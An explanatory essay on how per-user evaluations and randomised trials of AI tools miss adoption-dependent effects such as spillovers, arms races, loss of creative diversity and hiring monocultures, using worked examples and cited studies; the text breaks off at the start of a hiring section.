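# Why per-user evaluations of AI tools miss effects that depend on adoption patterns

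## What a per-user evaluation measures and what it holds fixed

A per-user evaluation of an AI tool compares people who have the tool with people who do not, while everyone else's use of it stays the same. Companies, universities and public bodies run these evaluations to find out, for example, whether a coding assistant makes programmers faster or a chatbot helps a novice with laboratory work. They measure the tool's effect on a user, such as minutes saved or points gained. Some consequences of a tool depend instead on its adoption pattern, which consists of the fraction of a population that uses it (the adoption share) and the groups those users come from. A per-user evaluation can miss these consequences even when researchers carry it out perfectly.

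The most rigorous kind of per-user evaluation is the randomised controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign some participants to get the tool, then compare the average outcomes of those with and without it. The two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for such trials, defines them as measuring the causal effect of AI access or use on a given outcome. A before-and-after test is cheaper. It measures the same people before and after they get the tool, so anything else that changed in the meantime can also affect the result. In a user study, researchers watch or interview people, often only a handful, as they work with the tool. This is a good way to learn where users stumble, but it usually gives no estimate of how they would have done without the tool.

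Randomised trials dominate the part of this work that feeds into AI policy. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who run "human uplift studies", which test how much access to a language model changes human performance. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomised trials with at least two arms. Samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Field studies inside companies can be larger. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reviews a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, whose productivity rose by 15% on average with a generative AI assistant. Still, a trial with 110 participants barely changes the share of people who use the tool in any sizeable population.

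### Outcomes that depend on other people's use

A little notation makes the gap visible. Write Y(z, p) for a person's average outcome, where z is 1 for a user and 0 for a non-user, and p is the adoption share. A trial estimates

Y(1, p) − Y(0, p)

at whatever share prevails while the trial runs. This is the direct effect of the tool at that share. A decision to give the tool to everybody changes something else, namely

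Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0),

the difference between a world where everyone uses the tool and a world without it. That is the total effect of full adoption. Adding and subtracting Y(0, 1) splits it into two parts:

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] + [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)].

The direct effect at full adoption, Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1), is how much better off a user is than a lone hold-out. The spillover, Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0), is the change in a non-user's outcome when everyone else adopts the tool. Both groups in a trial face the same level of adoption, p, so subtracting one group's average from the other's removes any effect of other people's use that is the same for both groups.

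The same bookkeeping works for partial adoption. If a fraction p of people use the tool, the average outcome differs from that of a world without it by

p × [Y(1, p) − Y(0, p)] + [Y(0, p) − Y(0, 0)].

The total effect includes the trial's estimate, multiplied by the share of people who use the tool. The trial does not measure Y(0, 0), the outcome when nobody has the tool.

The trial's estimate equals the total effect of full adoption if there is no interference between units. *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (Hu, Li and Wager, 2021) defines this condition as one person's outcome not depending on the treatments other people receive. Then p drops out of Y(z, p), the spillover is zero, and the direct effect is the same at every share. The condition is usually assumed as part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which also requires the treatment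 to be the same for everyone who gets it. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), a review for economists, says that assuming no interference greatly simplifies analysis but is implausible in many cases. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) traces concern about interference back at least to a 1916 paper by Ross, and credits Halloran and Struchiner with separating the different effects in 1995.

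Without the assumption, Hu and colleagues point out, each of n people has 2ⁿ potential outcomes, one for every way of assigning the treatment. For 100 people, that is a 31-digit number. Writing Y(z, p) greatly reduces the number by assuming that only the share of users matters, not which people they are. This simplification is reasonable for a large anonymous market but poor for an office, where it matters whether the colleague at the next desk has the tool. Y(z, p) also leaves out past use. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models a person's payoff as depending on both their own history of use and what others are doing now, because relying on AI can reduce the practice that maintains independent skill.

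### A contest for twenty interviews

Suppose 100 applicants compete for 20 interviews, and each applicant's chance of getting one is proportional to a weight. Everyone starts with a weight of 1, so each has a 20% chance. A tool that polishes applications then doubles the weight of anyone who uses it. If 5 applicants use it, the weights sum to 105, so a user's chance is 20 × 2/105, or 38.1%, and a non-user's is 20 × 1/105, or 19.0%.

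| Applicants using the tool | A user's chance | A non-user's chance | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20.0% | 20% |
| 5 | 38.1% | 19.0% | 20% |
| 50 | 26.7% | 13.3% | 20% |
| 99 | 20.1% | 10.1% | 20% |
| 100 | 20.0% | – | 20% |

A researcher who gives the tool to 5 of the 100 applicants at random correctly finds a gain of about 19 percentage points over non-users. The gain would be about 13 points with 50 users and about 10 with 99, and those findings would also be correct. As long as some applicants lack the tool, users do exactly twice as well as non-users. But the average success rate stays at 20% however many applicants have the tool, so when all 100 have it, each is back at 20%.

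The direct effect at full adoption is about +10 points and the spillover is about −10, so the total effect is zero. This calculation needs the direct effect at full adoption. Adding the spillover of −10 to the 19 points from the early trial would wrongly suggest that the tool raises the average by 9 points. *Detecting Treatment Interference under the K-Nearest-Neighbors Interference Model* (2022) makes the general point that when the direct effect varies with other people's treatment, the total effect may not split neatly into direct and indirect parts.

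The loss goes unnoticed partly because it is spread over so many people. When 50 of the 100 applicants use the tool, one more who takes it up gains about 13 points, and the other 99 together lose the same amount, roughly 0.13 points each. No trial of ordinary size could detect so small a change in any one person. Hu and colleagues prove that when each person gets the treatment independently at random, the average direct effect plus the average indirect effect (the summed effect of one person's treatment on everybody else) equals the effect on the average outcome of slightly raising everyone's chance of treatment. In the interview contest, raising everyone's chance leaves the average outcome unchanged whatever share of applicants use the tool, so the harm to others must exactly cancel the gain to the user.

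The key number in the table is the non-user's chance, which falls from 20% to 10%. Researchers normally treat the control group's result as the baseline and don't examine it further. A simple before-and-after test of the whole pool would do better here than the randomised trial because it would compare 20% with 20%, provided nothing else had changed in between.

The example assumes a fixed number of interviews. If better applications persuaded employers to interview more people, the average would rise. If the tool took each applicant an hour or required a fee, every applicant would end up slightly worse off than before it existed. The example also leaves out the effect on employers, who may learn less about an applicant from a polished application that anyone can produce. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studies this problem with cover letters.

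### Homogenisation, stratification and arms races

Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of what a population produces or decides, even if each product or decision improves. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, put a formula to it for creative work. With N creators who each adopt the same model with probability p, the expected cost to a user of being unoriginal is

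γ × [1 − (1 − p + p·e^(−Δ))^(N−1)],

where γ is the value of standing out and Δ is how much more alike two of the model's outputs are than two unaided human ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Take 101 creators and a Δ of only 0.01, figures chosen purely for illustration. The cost comes to 9% of γ when a tenth of creators adopt, 39% when half do and 63% when all do. A rating of one person's story does not contain p anywhere, and so cannot register this.

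Stratification is the widening of differences between groups because they adopt a tool, or benefit from it, at different rates. It can happen without any spillover. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) analyses a survey of 1,163 US adults in which 73% of those without a high-school diploma rarely or never used AI, against 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Suppose everyone else in both groups gained 10 points on some test from using it. The less educated group would gain 2.7 points on average and the graduates 5.9, so the gap between them would grow by 3.2 points, even though the tool has the same effect on every user. Measuring this requires a separate adoption share for each group instead of a single p.

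An arms race is a contest over relative position in which each party gains by adopting a tool, but the gains cancel when everyone adopts it. The interview contest is a pure case. Real markets are rarely pure cases, because a tool may also create value. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) finds sales gains in field experiments at an online retailer, but warns that the estimates may change once competing platforms deploy similar technology. Rivals' changes in pricing or advertising could shrink or enlarge the gains.

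Spillovers can also be benefits, in which case a per-user test understates the total benefit. Vaccination is the standard example, since a vaccinated person is less likely to infect others. Imagine a town where 10 people in 100 would catch a disease if nobody were vaccinated, and where only 1 unvaccinated person in 100 catches it once nearly everyone is. A trial run at that late stage could measure a benefit of at most 1 percentage point, although the vaccine has lowered the town's infection rate by at least 9. A spillover can also help some people and harm others. In the theoretical market of *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026), investors' adoption of more capable algorithms makes the price more informative to an investor who can do only limited analysis, makes it less informative to one who can already do advanced analysis, and lowers the gain from upgrading. The numerical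 calculations reached an equilibrium in 147 of 180 parameter settings, and all three effects appeared in all 147. This result comes from a model and isn't based on market data, but it shows that a single figure for "the spillover" may be an average over people who gain and people who lose.

### Estimating effects without a trial

Tools are often released before anyone has run a randomised trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that comparing people who chose to adopt a tool with people who did not can then introduce severe selection bias, because early adopters tend to be more skilled or more motivated. Two methods for dealing with this bias recur in the cases below.

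Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. If output rises by 8% in firms that introduced a tool and by 3% in similar firms that did not, the tool's estimated effect is 5 percentage points, assuming output in both sets of firms would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Spillovers can bias this estimate. If the adopters took customers from the comparison firms, the tool affected those firms too.

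An instrument is a factor that changes adoption but affects the outcome in no other way, so researchers can use it to separate a tool's effect from differences between the people who choose to use it and those who don't. Suppose a supplier turns on its tool region by region, as its servers become ready. People in the early regions use the tool more because they got access first, not because they are more eager or more able. A difference in outcomes between early and late regions is therefore evidence of the tool's effect, unless the order of the rollout is also related to something like local wealth.

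### When a per-user test is enough

A per-user test is sufficient when one person's use does not affect another's outcome and access is equal. Many questions meet or nearly meet these conditions. For example, AI scribes draft a physician's notes of a consultation. The time one physician spends on paperwork hardly depends on whether a physician at another clinic has the software, so a trial in a few clinics can provide good evidence of what would happen if every clinic bought it. The benefit may still be uneven. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* notes that the time savings go mainly to physicians who were already slow at documentation. A per-user trial can detect this if it reports results for subgroups.

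Whether an effect can be measured one user at a time depends on the outcome as well as the tool. A cover-letter assistant affects the time an applicant spends writing regardless of who else uses it, but its effect on the applicant's chance of an interview depends on how many other applicants use it.

Per-user tests also correctly answer whether an individual should use a tool, even where spillovers are large. In the contest above, an applicant is better off using the tool at every adoption share, and the trial result supports that choice. The result becomes misleading when a ministry or a university careers office reads it as a forecast of what happens if everyone uses the tool. Per-user tests also suit research on misuse. Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed concerned, at least in part, whether a language model could enable worst-case harm by an attacker. It is right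 for such studies to measure what one person can do with access, at least until defenders' use of the same models becomes part of the question.

### How far current evaluation practice recognises the gap

The 2026 evaluation literature mostly treats people's effects on one another as a source of error to remove. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* observes that earlier reporting standards neglected spillover, and lists interference among the threats to a trial's validity. In its example, an employee with the tool passes AI-generated templates to colleagues in the control group. The colleagues' performance improves, so the estimated effect shrinks. One remedy is cluster randomisation, in which researchers assign whole teams or classes to the tool instead of individuals.

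That remedy can measure the total effect as well as prevent spillover between groups. If researchers gave the tool to all the applicants in some job pools and to none in others, they would find 20% in both groups and correctly conclude that the total effect is zero. This works only if each cluster includes all the people or firms that compete with each other. Randomising by team accounts for shared templates but not for competition between firms. A saturation design goes further by assigning different adoption shares to whole markets. The guidelines also offer a model sentence for reporting results, with slots for the population, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period. It has no slot for the adoption share, which a researcher would have to add under scope.

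The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed keeping the two groups apart with staggered schedules, restricted laptops and blocked websites, and offering an amnesty to participants who admit to having cheated. These measures protect the estimate of the direct effect, but they also make the trial less like a world in which most people have the tool. The interviewees recognised that spillovers become harder to keep out as a study comes closer to realistic long-term use. Similar caveats now appear in the trials themselves. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), a global randomised experiment that gave scientists AI-generated critiques of their manuscripts, notes that the size of its effects may change as baseline use rises. The experiment itself raised baseline use slightly, since scientists who received the feedback became more likely to use AI tools in later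 writing.

Other frameworks start with the people a user study leaves out. Drawing on air pollution research, Parikh and colleagues distinguish personal exposure to AI, which is a person's own deliberate use, from ambient exposure, which reaches people through feeds, insurers and hospital triage whether or not they have ever used a chatbot. They compare existing experiments to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory. They also argue that AI violates both parts of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), because one person's use can change what an algorithm shows to others and because a system that adapts to each user amounts to many treatments rather than one. Their paper proposes a research agenda but does not estimate any spillovers.

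*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, presented at a 2026 conference with proceedings dated 2027) comes closer to a procedure. It is named for its six stages: Contextualize, Identify, Represent, Compare, Learn and Extend. In its running example, a school system worries that teachers and pupils will rely too heavily on a chatbot. Evaluators define the concern, design scenarios in which the behaviour would show, run trials with people, analyse the results, report them to the school and keep monitoring afterwards. The aim is to extend evaluation from primary effects, which are the model's outputs, to secondary effects such as changed workflows and tertiary effects such as long-run learning. At the third stage, evaluators can recruit people who do not use AI and give their responses extra weight, on the grounds that higher-order effects reach non-users too.

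In the notation above, this measures Y(0, p), which most evaluations never examine separately. But the spillover is Y(0, p) − Y(0, 0), and no stage of CIRCLE varies the adoption share to estimate Y(0, 0). Over several years of monitoring, p would rise, but its effect would be hard to separate from those of other changes in the school.

*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation at Virginia State University. FRAME is building a "testing sandbox", where large remote panels work through realistic tasks with commercial AI systems, and a "metrics hub" that turns the records into indicators for decision-makers. The paper divides evidence into three layers: abstract knowledge from benchmarks, contextual knowledge from pilots and audits, and systematic knowledge of cumulative effects across many sites. Schwartz and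 Waters acknowledge that AI affects people who never use it, and they plan to report use and non-use by group, the kind of data needed to anticipate stratification. But panellists who each complete a set task are not competing for the same interviews or selling stories to the same readers, so a larger panel makes the per-user estimate more precise without capturing how some people's use affects others.

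Of these frameworks, Azad and Baten's comes closest to treating the adoption share as a quantity in its own right. They estimate Δ before launch from samples of a model's output and of unaided human work, without observing people using the model. For short stories, advertising slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects, the outputs of each of the three language models they tested were more alike than the human work. They measured Δ but assumed the formula that converts it into a loss at a given p. They chose that formula for its convenient shape, and nobody has yet checked it against markets with different adoption shares.

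*AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda by a large group of economists, psychologists and computer scientists, explains why such checks are hard to replace with theory. Existing economic models can represent externalities, but researchers know little about how people change their decisions when they deal with AI, or about what large numbers of people and AI systems do together. Phased releases may make it easier to observe different adoption shares in practice. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues remarked that companies often release products in phases anyway, because they cannot supply everybody at once, and that researchers have made too little use of this. When server capacity or geography sets the order of release, the adoption share differs between places for reasons that have little to do with the people who live there.

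## Story writing: better stories that resemble each other

The best-known evidence that an AI tool can improve each person's work while making everyone's work more alike comes from short stories. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) randomly assigned 293 people in the United Kingdom to three groups and asked each person to write an eight-sentence adventure story. One group wrote unaided, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the third could ask for up to five. About 88% of those who could ask for ideas did so. They could not copy and paste the ideas, so they had to write the stories themselves.

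A separate panel of 600 people then rated about six stories each, without knowing that some writers had received help. They scored each story's novelty and its "usefulness", meaning how well it suited teenage and young adult readers and how likely it was to become a published book. Access to one idea raised novelty by 5.4% and usefulness by 3.7% compared with unaided writing. Access to five raised them by 8.1% and 9.0%.

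The gains went mostly to less creative writers. Before the task, each participant took a quick creativity test by listing ten words as different from one another as possible. Among low scorers, access to five ideas raised novelty by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5%, and the panel found their stories up to 26.6% better written. They roughly caught up with high scorers, whose stories did well with or without the tool. Doshi and Hauser found no sign that the tool improved the best stories.

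A per-user evaluation would end there, with a positive result. Doshi and Hauser also compared the stories with each other. They converted each story to an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and scored from 0 to 100 how close each story was to the average of the others in its group. The score rose by 0.87 points with access to one AI idea and by 0.72 with access to five. These increases are 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.1-point range among unaided stories. Stories by writers with access were also about 5% closer to the AI's idea than unaided stories were, which suggests that the idea anchored the writers.

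*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) describes these percentages as the rise in similarity itself, but the average score rose only from about 90.0 to 90.8. Short adventure stories in English all get similar embeddings, so the score can vary only a little. We can't tell from the experiment whether a reader would notice a change of this size.

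The direction of the effect is better established than its size. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites a brainstorming experiment in which ideas produced with ChatGPT clustered together, and three studies in which human essays added two to eight times as much to collective diversity as GPT-4's essays. Wan and Kalman cite an experiment on advertising copy, where similarity rose by 60% when people had AI ghostwrite the text and by 32% when they had it review their own. These studies measure similarity differently, so their figures are not comparable.

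### Why the result resembles a social dilemma

In a social dilemma, each person does better by making a certain choice whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off if they all make it. Doshi and Hauser see a parallel in story writing. A writer who learns that AI-inspired stories get higher ratings has a reason to use the tool again. If enough writers and publishers respond that way, the stories on offer become less varied. No single writer has much reason to hold back, because one unaided story barely changes the overall variety.

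The paper says only that the dynamic "resembles" a social dilemma, and this caution is justified. The experiment showed that individual writers benefited and that the pool of stories narrowed, but not that writers or readers end up worse off overall, since nobody put a value on variety. It also compared only a group in which nobody had access to AI with groups in which everybody did, whereas in most real populations some people have access and others don't.

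### How variety falls as adoption rises

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, worked out what happens in between. They define collective diversity as the expected dissimilarity of two works drawn at random from the pool. Dissimilarity is 1 minus a similarity score computed from embeddings, so it is 0 for identical texts and approaches 1 for unrelated ones. If the similarity score could only be 1 (same kind) or 0 (different kind), diversity would be the chance that two random works are of different kinds.

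The measure agrees well with human judgement. Nguyen and colleagues had three people sort batches of 20 answers into groups that each expressed one idea. On average, answers from unaided people formed 7.5 groups, and answers taken directly from GPT-5.4 formed 1.8. Across ten batches, the number of groups correlated with the computed diversity at 0.98.

Now suppose a fraction p of people use the tool (the paper writes x), and draw two works at random from everything the population produces. Both authors worked unaided with probability (1 − p)², both used the tool with probability p², and exactly one used it with probability 2p(1 − p). Write D_H for the average dissimilarity of two unaided works, D_A for that of two AI-assisted works, and D_HA for that of an unaided work and an assisted one. The diversity of the whole pool is then

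D(p) = (1 − p)² D_H + p² D_A + 2p(1 − p) D_HA.

Average quality depends on each work's own score, while diversity depends on comparisons between pairs of works. If unaided works score Q_H on average, assisted works score Q_A, and a share p of the works is assisted, the pool averages (1 − p)Q_H + pQ_A. Quality therefore changes linearly with adoption, while diversity follows a curve.

Take D_H = 0.80, D_A = 0.30 and D_HA = 0.75, figures chosen for illustration.

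| Adoption share | Diversity | Part of the full quality gain | Part of the full diversity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.800 | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.794 | 5% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 0.764 | 20% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 0.650 | 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 0.300 | 100% | 100% |

At 5% adoption, only 1 pair in 400 consists of two assisted works, and those are the pairs that resemble each other most. A small trial therefore measures the full gain for each user but hardly any of the loss. With these figures, the formula simplifies to 0.80 − 0.10p − 0.40p², which falls nine times as steeply at full adoption as at zero adoption.

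As more people use the tool, users' stories become much less distinctive, mostly because they resemble each other, while non-users' stories stay almost as distinctive as before. When 5% of people use the tool, a user's story differs from a randomly chosen one by 0.73 on average, and a non-user's by 0.80. At full adoption, the average falls to 0.30 for users but would still be 0.75 for a single non-user. The total effect of −0.50 (from 0.80 to 0.30) consists of a direct effect of −0.45 and a spillover of −0.05.

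A little adoption can add variety if assisted works differ more from human works than human works do from each other. If the difference between human and assisted works (D_HA) is 0.85, diversity peaks at 0.804 when about 8% of people use the tool, then falls to the same 0.30 as adoption rises. Someone who ran a pilot at about 8% adoption and measured variety across the whole population's output would report a slight improvement.

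Doshi and Hauser detected the loss of variety with 293 writers by comparing stories within each group, so that each group served as a miniature population in which everybody or nobody had access to AI. Any researcher who keeps participants' work can do the same with almost no extra effort, because variety is a property of a set of finished texts, which can be put together afterwards. The method would not work for the contest for twenty interviews, where applicants take places from each other.

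### Who writes the final words

The sizes of D_A and D_HA, which the formula doesn't specify, depend heavily on how people divide the work with the AI. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in two domains. In one, participants proposed a creative hypothesis, for example about why stars might be disappearing one by one. In the other, they wrote a story of three to five sentences using three given words. Each domain had four tasks and eleven settings, with about 50 works per task and setting, or 2,200 works per domain. 450 people wrote hypotheses and 1,800 wrote stories. Other participants rated the works for quality, and the researchers used completion time as a measure of effort.

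One of the eleven settings was unaided work. The other ten were five ways of sharing the task, each tried with a single model and with a mixture of five models playing various personas. The last two columns of the table show how much diversity the mixture added at full adoption, in percentage points of the unaided level.

| Division of labour | Diversity at full adoption, single model | Added by mixture, hypotheses | Added by mixture, stories |
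|---|---|---|---|
| Person copies the AI's answer | Lowest, after the steepest fall | +43.8 | +46.2 |
| AI drafts, person edits | Below unaided, above copying | +4.4 | +13.5 |
| Person drafts, AI edits | Below unaided, above copying | +13.8 | +18.4 |
| Person gives ideas, AI writes | Below "AI gives ideas, person writes" | +13.2 | +18.4 |
| AI gives ideas, person writes | Above unaided for hypotheses, slightly below for stories | −2.0 | +7.6 |

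Copying the AI's draft improved quality more and saved more time than editing it or having the AI edit one's own, the other ways of working first compared. A busy user therefore has most reason to choose copying, which is also the worst for variety. In the disappearing-stars task, three of the AI's answers had some form of dark matter drifting across the galaxy, while three people working unaided suggested an artist erasing the stars, a massive cloud and energy-sucking aliens.

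*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that AI ideas do little harm as long as a person does the writing. Dong and Yakura asked 644 people to write metaphors, for instance for the most boring class they had ever attended, and to explain each one. Metaphors became more alike when the AI supplied the ideas. When people came up with their own metaphor and the AI suggested only the explanation, the metaphors stayed about as varied as unaided ones.

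The difference probably comes from what each study counted as an idea. Dong and Yakura offered writers five complete metaphors with explanations, which they could adopt word for word. This is close to having the AI draft and a person edit, a setting where Nguyen and colleagues also found a loss of variety. The "ideas" in Nguyen and colleagues' study were phrases of three to five words, so participants still had to write the answer. When Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the comparison, works with AI-written explanations were also more alike than unaided ones. In both experiments, variety fell mainly in the parts of the text that the AI had worded.

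The order of the work also matters. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories along chains of contributors who planned, wrote, reviewed and revised them. Raters found stories from all-AI chains more creative than those from all-human chains (5.1 against 4.4 out of 7), but the AI stories were far less varied (0.19 against 0.53 on a similar measure of diversity). Adding one person to an otherwise automated chain raised diversity to 0.40 if the person revised, 0.36 if they planned and 0.28 if they wrote the draft. With a human reviewer, who could only comment, diversity was 0.21. Human drafts started out varied, but two rounds of AI revision removed much of that variety.

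The AI agents in those chains all ran on GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. The result for reviewers still matters because many organisations plan to keep a "human in the loop" to check what an AI has written. These reviewers may catch mistakes, but in this experiment they had almost no effect on variety.

### Predicting the loss before launch

Before releasing a tool, a developer would like to know how much it will reduce variety. Nguyen and colleagues compared three models for predicting this. The simplest uses only the adoption share and the diversity of unaided works, so it predicts a similar decline for every tool. A richer model also uses the variety of the AI's outputs and their distance from human works, both of which developers can measure without any users.

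The richest model also includes the AI's influence on the finished work, written λ. If λ is 0.3, assisted works as a whole look like a blend of 70% unaided works and 30% raw AI output. Widespread light use can therefore reduce variety as much as rare heavy use. In the idealised version of this model, the loss is the same whether everyone uses a tool with a λ of 0.3 or 30% of people copy from it.

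The researchers tested the models by fitting them to nine of the ten AI settings and predicting the tenth, repeating this for each setting. On the 0-to-1 scale of diversity, the average errors were 0.031 for the simplest model, 0.022 for the richer one and 0.016 for the richest. An error of 0.016 is small compared with the collapse that copying causes, but it matters more for milder losses, such as the 6% fall when about half of participants chose to edit the AI's drafts. The test was fairly easy because the fitting data came from the same four tasks as the predictions. Nobody knows yet how well the models would predict results for a new kind of work.

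The study's main limitation is that it simulated adoption. To represent a population with 30% adoption, the researchers mixed 30% assisted works with 70% unaided ones. But people who choose to use a tool may write differently from people who don't. In a follow-up on hypotheses, the researchers offered AI help to 50 people in each of three settings and let them decide whether to use it. Between 50% and 67% accepted. Diversity was 0.84, 0.94 and 1.05 times the unaided level, close to the 0.83, 0.91 and 1.04 that mixing predicted.

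Here the simulation predicted the harm better than the benefit, since quality fell short of the prediction in all three settings. When the AI gave ideas and people wrote, mixing predicted a 5% gain in quality over unaided work, but quality was actually 5% lower.

One important gap in the follow-up is that participants never saw each other's work, whereas real writers do. Real writers might avoid a plot that has become a cliché or imitate one that sells, and either response would change D_H and D_A as adoption rises. The formula would still hold at each moment, but it would need current values of D_H and D_A instead of those measured before launch.

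### Varied models and personas

Wan and Kalman argue that the stories in the original experiment resembled each other because of how the experiment used GPT-4. Writers on the same topic all received ideas generated from the same prompt. When Wan and Kalman ran one of these prompts 30 times, the ideas had an average similarity of 91 out of 100. They then created ten AI personas, including a comedy-loving technophile from the Caribbean, and had each produce 30 ideas. Ideas from different personas had an average similarity of 83.

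They offered these ideas to writers in a smaller version of the experiment, which yielded 97 stories. Stories by writers with access to one idea were 0.49 points less similar to each other than unaided stories, and those by writers with access to five ideas were 0.36 points less similar. Neither difference was statistically significant. Although the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the one-idea group, about −1.4 to +0.5, excludes the original estimate of +0.87. The personas may not account for all of the change from the original result, because the ideas also came from a newer model, GPT-4o, and no group in the new experiment received ideas from the ordinary prompt.

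Nguyen and colleagues separate the effect of personas from that of using more models. When people copied the AI's stories, giving a single model personas raised diversity by 31 points relative to the unaided level, and adding four more models raised it by another 15. For hypotheses, the figures were 24 and 20. Combining personas and models helped much less when people wrote the final text themselves, presumably because there was less variety to recover.

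Dong and Yakura are more sceptical about personas. They built one for every participant from that person's age, education, first language and other details, and asked three models to do the metaphor task in character. Every simulated set of metaphors was less varied than every human set, including the one written with AI ideas. The most varied simulated set had about 75% of the variety of the unaided human set. Each simulated set came from a single model, though, so none gained variety from mixing models. The personas also described ordinary people, whereas those used by Wan and Kalman combined traits chosen to be as different as possible.

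Personas are easy to add, but an individual user has little reason to ask for an unusual one if the standard answer is good. The company that runs the tool could vary the prompts behind the scenes, but a per-user evaluation would not show that this was worth doing.

### Rewards for originality

Most participants in these experiments had nothing to gain from standing out. Jo and Raghavan (2026) tested a reward for originality in two randomised trials, reported in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 people wrote a product pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group could chat freely with an AI model while they wrote. Separately, half could earn a bonus for being among the most original, while the rest could earn one for meeting a standard of technical quality.

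Among people with AI access, the originality bonus made the camera pitches more varied on six of seven embedding measures. The stories were also more varied, but the difference was not statistically significant. In both trials, AI users with the bonus still produced less varied work than people writing alone. People competing on originality still used the AI but kept less of its wording. In their median pitch, 67% of three-word sequences came from the AI, compared with 87% in the group paid for quality. Their pitches were also slightly lower in technical quality.

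Editing made the texts less alike even without such a bonus. The AI's first full drafts were on average 43% more similar to each other than the texts people submitted. This suggests that experiments in which people only accept or reject a suggestion overstate the loss of variety. People who had used AI more for writing tended to keep more of its text, so familiarity alone may not solve the problem.

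Markets might supply the missing incentive. In the illustration above, a non-user's story is more distinctive than a user's by 0.07 at 5% adoption and by 0.45 at full adoption. If readers pay for distinctive work, the reward for writing unaided or rewriting heavily grows as the tool spreads. That would slow the fall in variety and might stop it before variety reaches its minimum. This effect depends on whether readers can find the unusual stories and want them.

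### Does less variety harm anyone?

Nobody has shown that similarity does harm, at least for stories. When many employers make the same hiring errors, particular applicants miss out on jobs, but when stories become more alike, it is much harder to identify anyone who is harmed. Someone who reads a single story benefits from the higher average quality and cannot notice the sameness, though someone who reads twenty might.

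The strongest reason to expect harm is the possible effect on the best works. Readers and publishers choose from many candidates, so they benefit more from a few outstanding ones than from a good average. Dong and Yakura found that AI ideas raised the ratings for novelty and surprise mainly among the weakest metaphors. There was much less benefit near the top, and none there for non-native English speakers. If the tool narrows the range of ideas without improving the best of them, a population that relies on it may miss ideas it would otherwise have found. This is plausible, but no experiment described here followed a pool of ideas long enough to see what came of it.

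The book market offers some evidence about how AI affects readers, though not directly about variety. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) found that monthly book releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and that books containing AI text made up more than half of 2025 releases. People used these books less than others. Even so, the paper estimates that AI books modestly increased consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay. An earlier version, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, put the gain at 7% in 2025. On this evidence, readers have benefited slightly so far because the many new books, though mostly mediocre, include some that people want.

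*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) examines 14,419 self-published genre-fiction ebooks. According to a summary in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), books with substantial AI text, none of which disclosed the use of AI, took top sales ranks from books with no detected AI text. This spillover affects authors who may never have used AI, but it comes from competition and would occur even if the AI books varied widely.

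*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) argues, without measuring it, that the harm falls first on minority groups, whose ways of writing and seeing the world disappear from the output, and then on everyone else, because much creative work starts at the margins. An experiment by Dong and Yakura gives this claim some indirect support. Without AI, non-native English speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers, with similar quality ratings. When participants were given AI ideas, the difference in variety was no longer detectable. To find out whether readers miss this variety when it is gone, researchers would have to vary the share of AI-assisted stories on offer and see what people choose to read.

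## Hiring algorithms: many employers using the same ranking

Many employers get their screening software from the same few suppliers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2023 more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue. Researchers call this a monoculture, meaning that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm and so make the same errors. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region planted with a single crop. In hiring, if every employer overlooks the same good applicant, they all miss a good worker and the applicant misses out on a job.

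*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows, using a model, that an algorithm can be more accurate than each firm's own recruiters and still lower the total quality of hires once every firm uses it. Unlike the farming comparison, which suggests that a monoculture does well until something unusual happens, the model produces this harm under ordinary conditions.

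### Two firms and three candidates

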